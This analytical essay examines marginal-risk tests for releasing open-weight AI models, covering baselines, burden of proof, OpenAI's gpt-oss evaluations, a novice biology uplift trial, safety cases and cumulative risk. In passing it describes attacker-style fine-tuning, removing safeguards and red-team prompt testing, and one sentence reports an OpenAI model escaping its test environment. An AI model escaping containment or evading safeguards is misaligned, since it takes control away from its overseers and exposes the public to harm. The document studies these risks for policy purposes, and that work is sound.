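People who want a risk limit and people who reject the test both think that a small marginal risk is not enough to justify a release. They can still disagree about particular models, because the first group limits total risk and the second sets a standard for each developer's own conduct. The table compares three hypothetical releases by expected deaths a year. It uses an illustrative version of the second group's standard, under which no developer may publish a model that would cause more than 10 deaths a year if it were the only one available.

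| Release | Existing total | Deaths added | Deaths if it were the only model | Limit of 60 on the total | Limit of 10 on each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest new tool, low total | 20 | 2 | 2 | allow | allow |
| Modest new tool, high total | 59 | 2 | 2 | refuse | allow |
| Copy of a dangerous model | 40 | 0 | 30 | allow | refuse |

The limit on total risk blocks a fairly safe tool when other models have already brought the total up to the limit, whereas a limit on each model would allow it. The limit on total risk allows the copy, which adds no risk, and would also have allowed the dangerous original, which raised the total only from 10 to 40. Someone who thinks no company should publish a model like the original will find that intolerable, even though total risk stayed within the limit.

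Replacing the test with a standard for each model would still require someone to estimate how dangerous the model would be by itself and to decide how much danger is too much. The evidence for those judgments is as thin as the evidence for total risk. Some critics respond by demanding a very high level of assurance from the developer. After an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, David Krueger, who has argued about AI risk for more than a decade, wrote that the company needed to demonstrate safety to a very high level of confidence, whether or not people thought the worst possibility likely. That demand does not depend on what other companies' models can do.

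A copy of a dangerous model that has already been released is the hardest case for both camps. Supporters of a limit can point out that refusing to release the copy saves nobody this year. Those who reject the marginal-risk test would still refuse, in part because a company that copies a dangerous release makes the next one look normal. No test of the model can show whether a refusal would influence the next developer, because that depends on how companies and governments behave.

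## Which situation to compare with

The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on what the assessor compares it with. A copy of a dangerous model that people can already download adds no risk compared with the models already available, but a great deal compared with a world that has only search engines. Both calculations are correct, so someone has to choose the comparison before evidence about a new model can count for or against its release.

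### Five baselines

According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, studies of uplift for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons typically use internet searches as the baseline, explicitly or implicitly. This comparison shows how much a model would help someone who has no other AI. The assessor treats as given whatever harm people can already do with search engines, textbooks and published papers. The comparison has become harder to run because search engines now show AI-written answers.

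An assessor who compares against a fixed year such as 2023 measures how much danger has grown since then and accepts everything available by the cut-off date as part of the baseline. The 2023 baseline already includes some AI, because people could query GPT-4 and download Llama 2 that year, so "pre-AI" is a loose name for it. An assessor who picks an earlier date attributes more of today's danger to AI, and the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues include no rule for choosing the date.

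An assessor who wants to know what a single release would change today compares it with the best open-weight model already available. The assessor then takes all earlier releases as given, along with any harm they make possible. This baseline is fairly easy to measure because anyone can download an open model and test it. Williams and colleagues point out that for closed models, an outsider may have to rely on the developer's claims, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.

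The best closed model behind its safeguards is the right comparison for measuring how much risk openness itself adds. Kapoor and colleagues also allow a comparison with the same model offered only through an API. The assessor assumes that the closed service will be available and that its safeguards will stay about as strong as they are now. For some developers, offering only an API is a real alternative. Tse and colleagues think the useful question is often which release channel to choose, not whether to release at all. They cite GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework. Z.AI first gave access to vetted security partners, later widened access and added an API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

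Finally, the assessor can compare the release with a future in which a rival soon publishes an equal model anyway. The result shows how much sooner the release would bring the added danger. This comparison assumes a decision that the rival hasn't made yet.

### One release, opposite verdicts

Suppose a novice's chance of completing some harmful task within a year is 2% with the internet alone. It is 4% with the best closed model behind its safeguards, 7% with the best existing open-weight model, and 8% with a new open-weight model that a developer wants to publish. A regulator will tolerate an increase of up to 3 percentage points.

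| Baseline | Chance before | Chance with the new model | Marginal risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 2% | 8% | 6 points | refuse |
| Safeguarded closed model | 4% | 8% | 4 points | refuse |
| Best existing open model | 7% | 8% | 1 point | allow |

If a rival will publish an equal model in four months, the extra 1 point lasts only a third of a year, so the release adds about 0.33 points over the year. The regulator would allow the release in this case too. Two officials could agree on every percentage in the table and still reach opposite verdicts because they compare the release with different situations.

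The same 3-point tolerance is stricter in the rows with lower baselines. Adding it to each baseline gives a ceiling of 5% measured from the internet, 7% from the closed model and 10% from the best open model. People who argue about the baseline may therefore be disagreeing about how high a chance of harm to accept. An official who wanted a ceiling of 5% could keep the best open model as the baseline and set the tolerance at minus 2 points.

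In this example, novices can already download a model that gives them a 7% chance, and a novice determined to do harm would presumably use it rather than the closed one. If the developer kept the new model behind an API with equally good safeguards, the chance would stay at 7% rather than fall to 4%, so withholding the weights would prevent 1 point of risk. The 4-point figure would describe what withholding prevents only if no comparable open model existed, or if novices didn't use the one that does.

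Researchers can investigate how many people would use the existing open model, since, as Williams and colleagues warn, some may not know about it or may find it hard to switch. Suppose half of the novices would stay with the closed service and half would find the existing open model. Their average chance would be 5.5%. If the new model were well known and easy enough for all of them to use, it would add 2.5 points, rather than the one point in the table. Evidence about what people use can therefore change the answer to the same question considerably.

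The comparison with a rival's future release depends on a forecast of whether and when the rival will publish. If there is an even chance that the rival publishes in four months and otherwise nobody does so within the year, the expected increase is half of 0.33 plus half of 1, or about 0.67 points. The calculation also treats a month of danger as equally bad whenever it comes. If software owners or laboratories would use the four months to strengthen their defences, the same model would do less harm after the delay, and the calculation would understate the benefit of waiting.

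### Policies that leave the baseline unstated

Developers often don't make clear which of these comparisons they mean. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies don't consistently specify whether the baseline is fixed or moving. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that developers have no shared baseline, whereas most mature safety-critical industries judge their systems against a stable one.

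Williams and colleagues collected company policies in October 2025, and the wording of some could change the verdict in the invented case. Amazon's policy concerned "material" uplift beyond public research or "existing tools, such as internet search". If an open-weight model counts as an existing tool, the new release adds 1 point; if not, it adds 6. Microsoft's policy expressly included "currently available open-weights models" in the comparison, which gives 1 point. Meta's most serious threshold applied when a threat scenario would not occur "without this particular model". On a literal reading, the new model would not meet that threshold, since seven of every eight successes would happen without it. Williams and colleagues couldn't tell how Meta applied the rule in practice. Some companies also cite a rival's weaker safeguards to justify weaker safeguards of their own.

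*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is also often unclear whether the baseline includes a developer's own earlier models or only those of competitors. Suppose the developer in the example had also published the 7% model, and the best open model from anyone else gave novices a 3% chance. The developer's new model would add 1 percentage point if the baseline included the 7% model and 5 points if it didn't. For open weights, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* rejects including the developer's own models and calls it "a slippery slope", because a developer could then cite the danger of its last release to excuse the next.

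But excluding the developer's own models means that the same model would add 1 point if a newcomer published it and 5 if the established developer did, although the public would face the same danger. That difference makes sense for assigning responsibility, since the established developer created most of the existing risk, but not for predicting what this release will do. An assessor has to know which purpose the figure is for.

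Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use and disclose more about the factors that affect risk. A developer could also report the result against several baselines, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. However, a trial that compares the new model with the internet, an open model and a closed service needs four groups of participants instead of two. With a fixed budget, each group is smaller and its result less certain. Results from different developers would also be hard to compare unless they used the same baselines, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* observes that baselines are often difficult to establish.

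### OpenAI's gpt-oss release

OpenAI used several comparisons when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describe the results for the larger model, including scores for versions that OpenAI had altered to imitate what an attacker might do with the weights.

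OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model to what the company calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice enough help to create a known biological threat. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It answered no to both questions. The first question concerned how dangerous the model itself could become, and the second compared it with other open models, a baseline that changes as new ones are released.

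That baseline changed while OpenAI was still testing. At first, OpenAI mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with R1-0528, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that the altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI then added two newly released Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and concluded that both were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. OpenAI and SecureBio used different sets of tests, so their results don't show exactly how much the marginal risk fell. But competitors' releases had clearly made gpt-oss look less like an advance.

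OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with o3, one of its own closed models. Wallace and colleagues report that the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the know-how that specialists seldom write down, and lower on the other in-house biology tests. But the model card, which used a slightly different version of gpt-oss, puts o3 ahead on tacit knowledge too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives the gap as 1.2 points in o3's favour. Such small differences are hard to interpret, since Wallace and colleagues warn that the uncertainty range on some tests is several points wide.

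For most of the biology comparisons, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues chose it as an upper limit on what an attacker might get from the closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. This baseline is lenient toward an open release, because the public could use o3 only with its safeguards in place. In the invented case, it would replace the closed model's 4% with whatever a novice could achieve if every safeguard had failed.

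The company published scores for human experts as well.

| Biology test | Expert score | Result for the models |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | all higher |
| Correcting errors in published procedures | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | all lower than both |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | all between the two |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | all lower |

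These figures help readers judge how capable the models were, but they don't measure what gpt-oss would add. On the virology test, for example, every model scored above the average expert, so a release could reach that level without improving on the models already available. A comparison with an earlier year's technology might have shown a large increase. Expert scores also don't show how much more a novice would gain from a model than from a search engine, because experts already have most of the knowledge a novice lacks.

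Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and that the marginal risk of releasing it was small. They hadn't altered the competing open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But the comparison may also have made the release look safer than it was. OpenAI found that no single open model consistently beat the others, so the model that came closest to gpt-oss could differ from test to test. An attacker would have to know about several models and switch between them to get the best result on each test.

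The 2026 version of the paper (Wallace et al.) describes the "net new harm" of the release as limited, but the researchers measured test scores rather than harm. They acknowledge that models with similar scores may differ in risk, for example because one is easier to run or makes up fewer answers.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for relying on "a moving target" without external oversight. OpenAI consulted outside experts and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, but it made the release decision itself. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. By then, gpt-oss was itself one of the existing models a developer could compare a new release with.

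The gpt-oss case doesn't show which standard OpenAI would have followed if its two questions had produced different answers. If gpt-oss had reached High capability but Kimi K2 had reached it first, a comparison with open models would have favoured release, but a limit at High would have ruled it out. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI put more emphasis on differences from existing technology than in earlier releases because it would have few ways to intervene after publishing the weights. Someone could use the same fact to argue for more emphasis on absolute risk, since a permanent mistake is worse than one the company can correct. Wallace and colleagues also say that developers should consider absolute risk.

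### How long a lead lasts

The time open models take to catch up with closed ones affects how much sooner a release brings danger. If they usually take six months, publishing a model as capable as the best closed ones makes its capabilities freely available about six months early. In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated the lag at six months to a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated the estimate. In the invented case, a 1-point increase that lasted six months would add half a point over the first year, and one that lasted a year would add the full point.

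A single estimate of how far open models trail closed ones hides large differences between tasks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model of December 2025, scored higher than OpenAI's closed GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests. In January 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.5 set records for searching and browsing the web. Neither result shows how far open models trail in helping someone carry out an attack, which is the lag that matters here. Özcan and colleagues put the general performance gap at about 15%, but converting that gap into months requires knowing how quickly scores rise.

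An assessor must also account for safeguards. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the closed frontier, standard testing for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. Suppose the closed model in the invented case would give novices a 12% chance without its safeguards, but only 4% with them. The new open model, at 8%, would be less capable than the closed one but twice as useful to a novice. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by treating an open model as dangerous at a lower capability than a closed one.

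The lag between open and closed models depends on what developers choose to publish. If the leading open-weight developers kept their next models closed, the lag would grow even if their research continued at the same speed. A forecast that open models will catch up in six months therefore depends on someone deciding to release them. That may be a safe assumption about developers a regulator has no power over, but it is a poor reason for the regulator to permit a release it could stop.

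### Whether the facts can settle the choice

Defenders of the test can reply that the developer's decision determines the baseline, so the choice of baseline isn't arbitrary. A developer deciding whether to publish a model next week can't remove Kimi K2 from people's computers. The relevant alternative is the world as it will be if the developer doesn't publish, including the models people already have and any that rivals are likely to release.

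Climate scientists have had a similar dispute. A 2024 study by Müller and colleagues concluded that three ways of artificially cooling a world with high carbon dioxide levels would all lead to a higher risk of Arctic wildfires and thawing permafrost than a future with only moderate warming. A published reply, *Informative risk analyses of radiative forcing geoengineering require proper counterfactuals*, disputes the comparison. The moderate future is a relevant alternative if governments are choosing now between cutting emissions and relying on artificial cooling later. But once the world has warmed a great deal, that future is no longer available, and the relevant alternative is a hot world without the cooling. The same climate model can supply figures for both decisions.

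On this view, facts can at least rule out baselines that misdescribe the alternative to releasing the model. A developer who expects a rival to publish in four months may be wrong. It is also misleading to compare with an open model that hardly anyone uses, or with a safeguarded closed model if attackers routinely get past the safeguards. Better evidence could resolve these disagreements.

Critics answer that someone still has to choose which decision to assess. A company may consider one release, while a legislature considers a rule for every release over the next five years. A reader's comment on *marginal risk is bs*, an online post attacking the test, illustrates the difference with three imaginary developers, each with an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Whichever developer got there first would have only a 10% chance of making its AI safe. The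 chance of disaster is 89.28% with all three at work and 86.4% with two, so stopping only the third developer would lower the risk by 2.88 points, while stopping all three would lower it by 89.28 points. The probabilities are invented, and the result depends on the developers' chances being independent, but the gap between the two reductions comes entirely from whether the assessor treats the other developers' work as given.

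Measuring from existing models does not by itself treat past releases as acceptable, though that is the critics' more serious charge. An official can measure from 7%, think 7% is already far too high, and refuse any release that adds to it. No decision about the new model can bring the chance back down to 2%, because nobody can recall the earlier models. In the invented case, the best existing open model is the better baseline for finding out what a refusal would prevent, provided novices use it.

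The regulator's tolerance of 3 points is harder to defend in the same way. Measured from 7%, it permits a release that raises the chance of harm to 10%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the full 10%, including the 5 points that earlier open models added to what novices could do with the internet. The regulator can't justify the tolerance by saying those 5 points are in the past, because people would still be exposed to that risk after the release.

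## Who must prove what when evidence is thin

Even after choosing a baseline and a tolerance, a regulator may be unable to tell whether a release stays within that tolerance. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues graded seven studies of open-model misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six too incomplete to show an increased risk on their own.

### From "not shown" to "acceptable"

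An incomplete study of phishing leaves the marginal risk of phishing unknown. That uncertainty justifies publishing a model only under a rule that releases go ahead unless critics show they are dangerous. If developers had to show that a model was safe first, the same seven grades would be a reason to withhold it, since the six incomplete studies didn't show that open models were safe either.

Kapoor and colleagues called for more research and did not claim that the gaps in the evidence made release acceptable or that the studies were wrong. But governments needed a policy in the meantime, and in 2024 NTIA chose to monitor open models rather than restrict them, which left release as the default.

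A default presumption of safety or danger can also affect the assessment itself. The low rating for software flaws rested partly on the lack of known misuse. Kapoor and colleagues had seen dark web advertisements for tools that claimed to find flaws automatically, but couldn't tell whether these ran on open models. They also had positive reasons for the rating, including long experience with older flaw-finding tools. Still, successful attackers seldom publish their methods, and an assessor who presumed danger could have answered "unknown" on the same evidence.

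Both defaults have precedents. People may publish most books and software without first proving them harmless, whereas drug companies have to test a medicine before selling it. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators once took the absence of observed side effects in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe. After thalidomide and other failures, they required trials large enough to detect the harm in question. Which precedent fits open-weight models depends largely on how bad it would be to wrongly allow a release compared with wrongly blocking one.

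### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that a release would add serious harm, meaning more than the regulator tolerates. If the regulator restricts a model that would have done no such harm, society loses C, the value of the research, products and defences that the open model would have made possible. If the regulator allows a model that does add serious harm, society loses H, the harm minus whatever good the model does. Restricting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and releasing has an expected cost of p × H, so restricting is cheaper when

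p > C / (C + H)

The threshold is 50% when the two mistakes are equally bad, and 5% when H is nineteen times C. Someone who thought a wrongful restriction was four times as bad as a wrongful release would want to be more than 80% sure of serious harm before restricting anything.

Suppose two officials agree that a release has a 20% chance of adding serious harm. If one thinks wrongly allowing it and wrongly restricting it are equally bad, that official would allow it. If the other thinks wrongly allowing it is nineteen times worse, that official would restrict it. More research might change the 20%, but it can't settle how many months of delayed medical research are as bad as one death, or how much the freedom to publish is worth. The officials need judgments like these to compare the two mistakes.

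Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, derives the same rule in terms of odds. A regulator who considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay would restrict once p passed 1/101, just under 1%. For simplicity, the rule treats serious harm as something that either happens or doesn't. A regulator could extend it to harms of several sizes, but would then have to assign a value to each.

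If the regulator has a single figure for p, the formula settles the decision without a burden of proof, but thin evidence usually leaves a range. Suppose competent experts put p anywhere between 2% and 30%, and the threshold is 5%. A regulator who puts the burden on critics will in effect use the bottom of the range and allow the release, while one who puts it on the developer will use the top and restrict the release. So officials can agree on C and H, read the same studies, and still disagree about the release.

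### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953) gives the classic argument that this risk brings values into science. Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists who accept one have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic test, that it wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

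On this view, a researcher who says that an open model "poses no significant marginal risk" has already judged how bad an error would be.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists can report the probabilities of hypotheses without accepting or rejecting them, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His main argument was that a hypothesis can be put to many uses, and the harm from being wrong about it depends on the use. Evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be strong enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children.

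Jeffrey's reply suits the open-weights debate well. A finding about how much a model helps novices in a laboratory could inform a decision to publish its weights, a rule on screening DNA orders, or a university's security budget, and the consequences of error differ in each case. Researchers who report only whether the effect was significant apply one standard to every use, whereas reporting how likely effects of various sizes are lets each decision-maker apply a different threshold.

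Rudner anticipated the suggestion and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and so has judged the evidence good enough to accept it. This doesn't seem to follow, since someone can state a degree of confidence without treating it as an established fact about the world. Douglas (2000) gives a stronger answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Researchers risk error long before they report anything, when they choose a method, decide which data are sound and interpret the results. An official who receives only the final probability can't see those choices or correct for them.

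Douglas's example is the level of statistical significance, the standard a result must meet before researchers treat it as more than chance. In animal tests of a suspected poison, a stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Researchers can reduce both errors at once only with a better test, such as one that uses more animals. Many use their field's conventional level, but that level still favours one error over the other.

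Advisers must also put results into a form that officials can use. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that, for practical reasons, they can't do this without making value judgments. An adviser who has to call a risk "low", "medium" or "high", for instance, must decide where "low" ends. Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth having because it makes the largest value judgment, the ratio of H to C, explicit, even though the figure itself isn't free of values.

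### A trial with more than one reading

The most direct evidence on whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology shows how much the burden of proof can matter. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use language models and the internet, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together stand in for the process of making a virus. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a participant was in. The Frontier Model Forum and another outside body funded the trial but had no authority over its design.

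Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. But the group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

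Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a comparable model, and a regulator counts a doubling of novices' success as serious added harm. If the uncertainty in the published intervals follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 13% chance that the models at least double success on a typical task, and a 7% chance for the core sequence. The table uses the typical-task estimate in every row except the first.

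| Rule | Result from the trial | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Critics must show that models raise completion of the core tasks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without | release |
| Developer must rule out a doubling | interval reaches 2.62 | restrict |
| Developer must rule out a tripling | interval stays below 3 | release |
| Restrict if a doubling is more than 50% likely (H = C) | about 13% | release |
| Restrict if a doubling is more than 5% likely (H = 19C) | about 13% | restrict |

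As the third row shows, putting the burden on the developer doesn't always lead to a restriction, because the outcome also depends on what the developer has to rule out. If H were nine times C, the threshold would be 10%, between the 13% for a typical task and the 7% for the core sequence. The outcome would then depend on which of the two the regulator considered closer to a real attack.

Critics of open release can fairly object to the first rule, because the trial was too small to give them much chance of meeting it. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. The internet group's rate turned out much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need over 300 people in each group, about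 four times as many as took part. Requiring critics to find a significant effect in a trial this size comes close to deciding in favor of release beforehand.

The trial also supports Douglas's point about choices made before the final report. Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions. In the main analysis, which counted them as failures, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at one individual task, a difference that just missed conventional significance. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Hong and colleagues published both analyses, and either is a reasonable choice. A regulator worried about determined attackers might prefer the second, since people who persist are more like such attackers than those who drop out.

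The trial also doesn't directly measure the marginal risk of an open release. One group used closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters turned off, while the other had only the internet, not the open models people could already download. Hong and colleagues also gave both groups a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, which a real novice would have to obtain. But participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a worst case.

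The evidence was also becoming outdated during the trial. Two new models came out in those eight weeks, and the paper appeared six months after the trial ended. A regulator who requires critics to prove danger will often judge a new model by evidence about weaker ones. If the developer must prove safety instead, it can't rely on an old trial to clear a new model, and another trial may take most of a year.

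### Waiting for better evidence

The formula above compares only two options, release and restriction. Supporters of caution add a third, waiting for the results of further tests, because a developer can reverse a restriction but not a release.

A hypothetical model has a 20% chance of adding serious harm, with H at 30 and C at 10 in a common unit of loss. The threshold is 25%, so under the formula, the model should be released. A six-month delay would cause a loss of 1.5 if the model is harmless.

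| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.2 × 30 = 6 |
| Never publish | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Wait, learn whether the model is dangerous, then decide | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 1.2 + 6 = 7.2 |

Waiting six months is by far the best policy if it settles the question, but worse than publishing immediately if nobody learns anything. With these figures, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of learning the answer is more than one in five. So people who argue for delay must give a plausible account of what someone will find out in that time, as well as pointing out that release is permanent.

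Jeffrey contrasts betting that a lake has frozen hard enough with skating on it, since a bettor can choose how much to risk and a skater can't. Publishing weights is like skating, whereas offering the model to a few vetted users, or through an API, is closer to a small bet. It lets the developer learn something about misuse while it can still withdraw access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a similar tiered approach, which grants access where that can be done safely and otherwise defers it.

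But delaying release has drawbacks too. Kapoor and colleagues point out that several kinds of safety research require the weights, and that researchers can't reliably repeat experiments on closed models because companies keep retiring them. If an open model would help hospitals find flaws in their software, some may suffer attacks during the delay that they would otherwise have prevented, and those losses are irreversible too. Waiting is also less useful if a rival will soon publish an equal model, or if the most informative evidence would come only from seeing how the public uses the weights.

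Delays also tend to be renewed. After six months, a new uncertainty will usually have appeared, another six months will again seem to do little harm, and the developer may give up on a model it never found to be dangerous. A regulator could guard against this by stating at the start which question the delay should answer and what happens if the question is still unanswered when the delay ends.

*Beyond the Binary* goes further and concludes that developers must not release a model if they can't do so safely. One objection to this sort of precaution is that, read strictly, it requires a regulator to have proof that an option is safe, which can rule out every option. For example, nobody can prove that publishing a flaw-finding model is safe, but nobody can prove that withholding it is safe either, because an attacker may exploit a flaw that the model would have helped someone repair.

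A more careful version of precaution, the minimax rule, avoids the contradiction. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed it for cases where nobody can justify a probability. Under this rule, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If H is larger than C, the regulator restricts the model however small p is. Jeffrey calls this "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". The result depends heavily on which disasters the regulator thinks to include. If they include a cyberattack that only a widely shared defensive tool could have stopped, the rule may favour release.

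The case for precaution seems better expressed through the ratio of H to C. Someone who thinks a pandemic is far worse than a year's delay to research can defend a threshold of 1% or less and still count the losses from delay. That position forbids a great deal, but it never forbids both options at once, and opponents can see what they would have to dispute.

### Safety cases

Industries such as nuclear power and aviation put the burden of proof on developers through a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how one would work for advanced AI. The developer states what the system must achieve to count as safe, argues that it does so, supplies the evidence, and sets out the conditions under which the argument holds. An independent reviewer then looks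 for weaknesses before the company's board or a regulator decides. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

Putting the burden of proof on developers reverses what follows from the 2024 grades. If a developer submitted an analysis of phishing that skipped existing defences, the gap would count against the release rather than against the people worried about it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* favours giving developers this responsibility, while governments decide how much risk to accept and build enough expertise to check the companies' claims. One advantage is that developers can test a model before anyone else has it, while outside critics of an open release often can't start until the weights are public and the release can't be undone.

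People who want developers to carry the burden of proof can keep the marginal-risk test, because a safety case can rest on marginal risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a "marginal safety claim", in which an organisation that introduces AI into its evaluation of tenders argues that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old human one. A developer could similarly argue that publishing its model's weights would add no more than a stated amount to what attackers can already do, but it would have to justify the baseline and provide evidence for the comparison.

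Safety cases are harder to make for open-weight models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case against misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable of the harm. In a control case, the developer argues that safeguards will prevent it. Attackers with the weights can remove many of those safeguards, so an open-weight developer must rely mostly on inability, or on defences elsewhere in society that make the harm difficult even with the model's help.

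To demonstrate inability, a developer usually has to show that testers tried to get dangerous behaviour and failed. Kaur calculates how strong this evidence is. If a model responds harmfully to one prompt in a hundred, a test of 520 prompts will miss this only about 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence. If it does so once in a thousand prompts, the test will miss it 59% of the time. Kaur also considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe deployment is a hundred times worse than a delay, starts from even odds, and wants to tell a dangerous model from one that responds harmfully half as often. The regulator would need 915 prompts with no harmful response if the dangerous model responds harmfully to one in a hundred, but about 92,000 if it does so to one in ten thousand. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

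These figures assume that the prompts are independent and resemble what attackers would try. Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts if their methods succeed often against dangerous models and rarely against safe ones. Kaur still concludes that, for very rare harms, developers should stop relying on clean test results and say what other evidence they have.

Safety cases also tend to assume that someone can revisit them. Buhl and colleagues sketch one that allows for a year of improvements in how people use the model and for some further training. Once progress exceeds those margins, the developer must prepare a new case. An open-weight developer could also prepare a new case, but couldn't withdraw the model if that case failed. The original case would therefore have to cover whatever people might do with the weights for as long as anyone kept a copy.

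Critics of safety cases say they can create false assurance, because good ones are very hard to write and flawed ones are hard to detect. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Expense also matters, since a large company can pay for a trial with several hundred participants more easily than a university can.

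How much open release is restricted depends on the standard of safety as well as on who bears the burden of proof. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year. No trial or set of prompts could directly show that a risk is below that level. The developer would have to argue from how many people want to carry out such attacks, what else they would need, and which defences would stop them. If a regulator adopted that figure and accepted only test results as evidence, the burden of proof would amount to a ban on open weights.

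## How small increases add up across releases

A regulator who has chosen a baseline, a tolerance and a burden of proof can judge one release. But developers keep publishing models, and a rule that gives a sensible answer for each one can still let the total risk rise far above what the regulator would have accepted at the start.

### Why no single release fails

Suppose a regulator approves any release that adds at most d to the risk from the models available the day before. A series of n releases could then raise the total risk by as much as n × d, even though each release passed the test.

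Suppose a novice's chance of completing a harmful task within a year was 2% with the technology of 2023, and the regulator allows each release to increase it by up to 1 percentage point. Twelve releases that each add a full point raise the chance to 14%. If a developer had tried to release the twelfth model first, the regulator would have refused it for adding 12 points, although the public would have faced the same danger.

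A fixed baseline with a risk limit counts the total increase across releases. If the limit is 5 points above the 2023 level and each release adds one point, the first five releases reach the limit and the sixth fails, even though it adds no more risk than the first did.

| Rule | Twelve releases adding 1 point each | One release adding 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of 1 point over a moving baseline | allow all twelve | refuse |
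| Limit of 5 points over a fixed baseline | allow five, refuse the rest | refuse |

The first rule gives developers a reason to release in small steps. A developer whose model would add 12 points could instead publish twelve versions, each slightly better than the last, and comply every time. The rule also doesn't limit how fast the chance rises. If ten developers take turns, each publishing one model a year that adds a point, the chance rises by 10 points a year. A yearly cap of 3 points for all developers together would slow the increase, but the total could still reach 12 points after four years.

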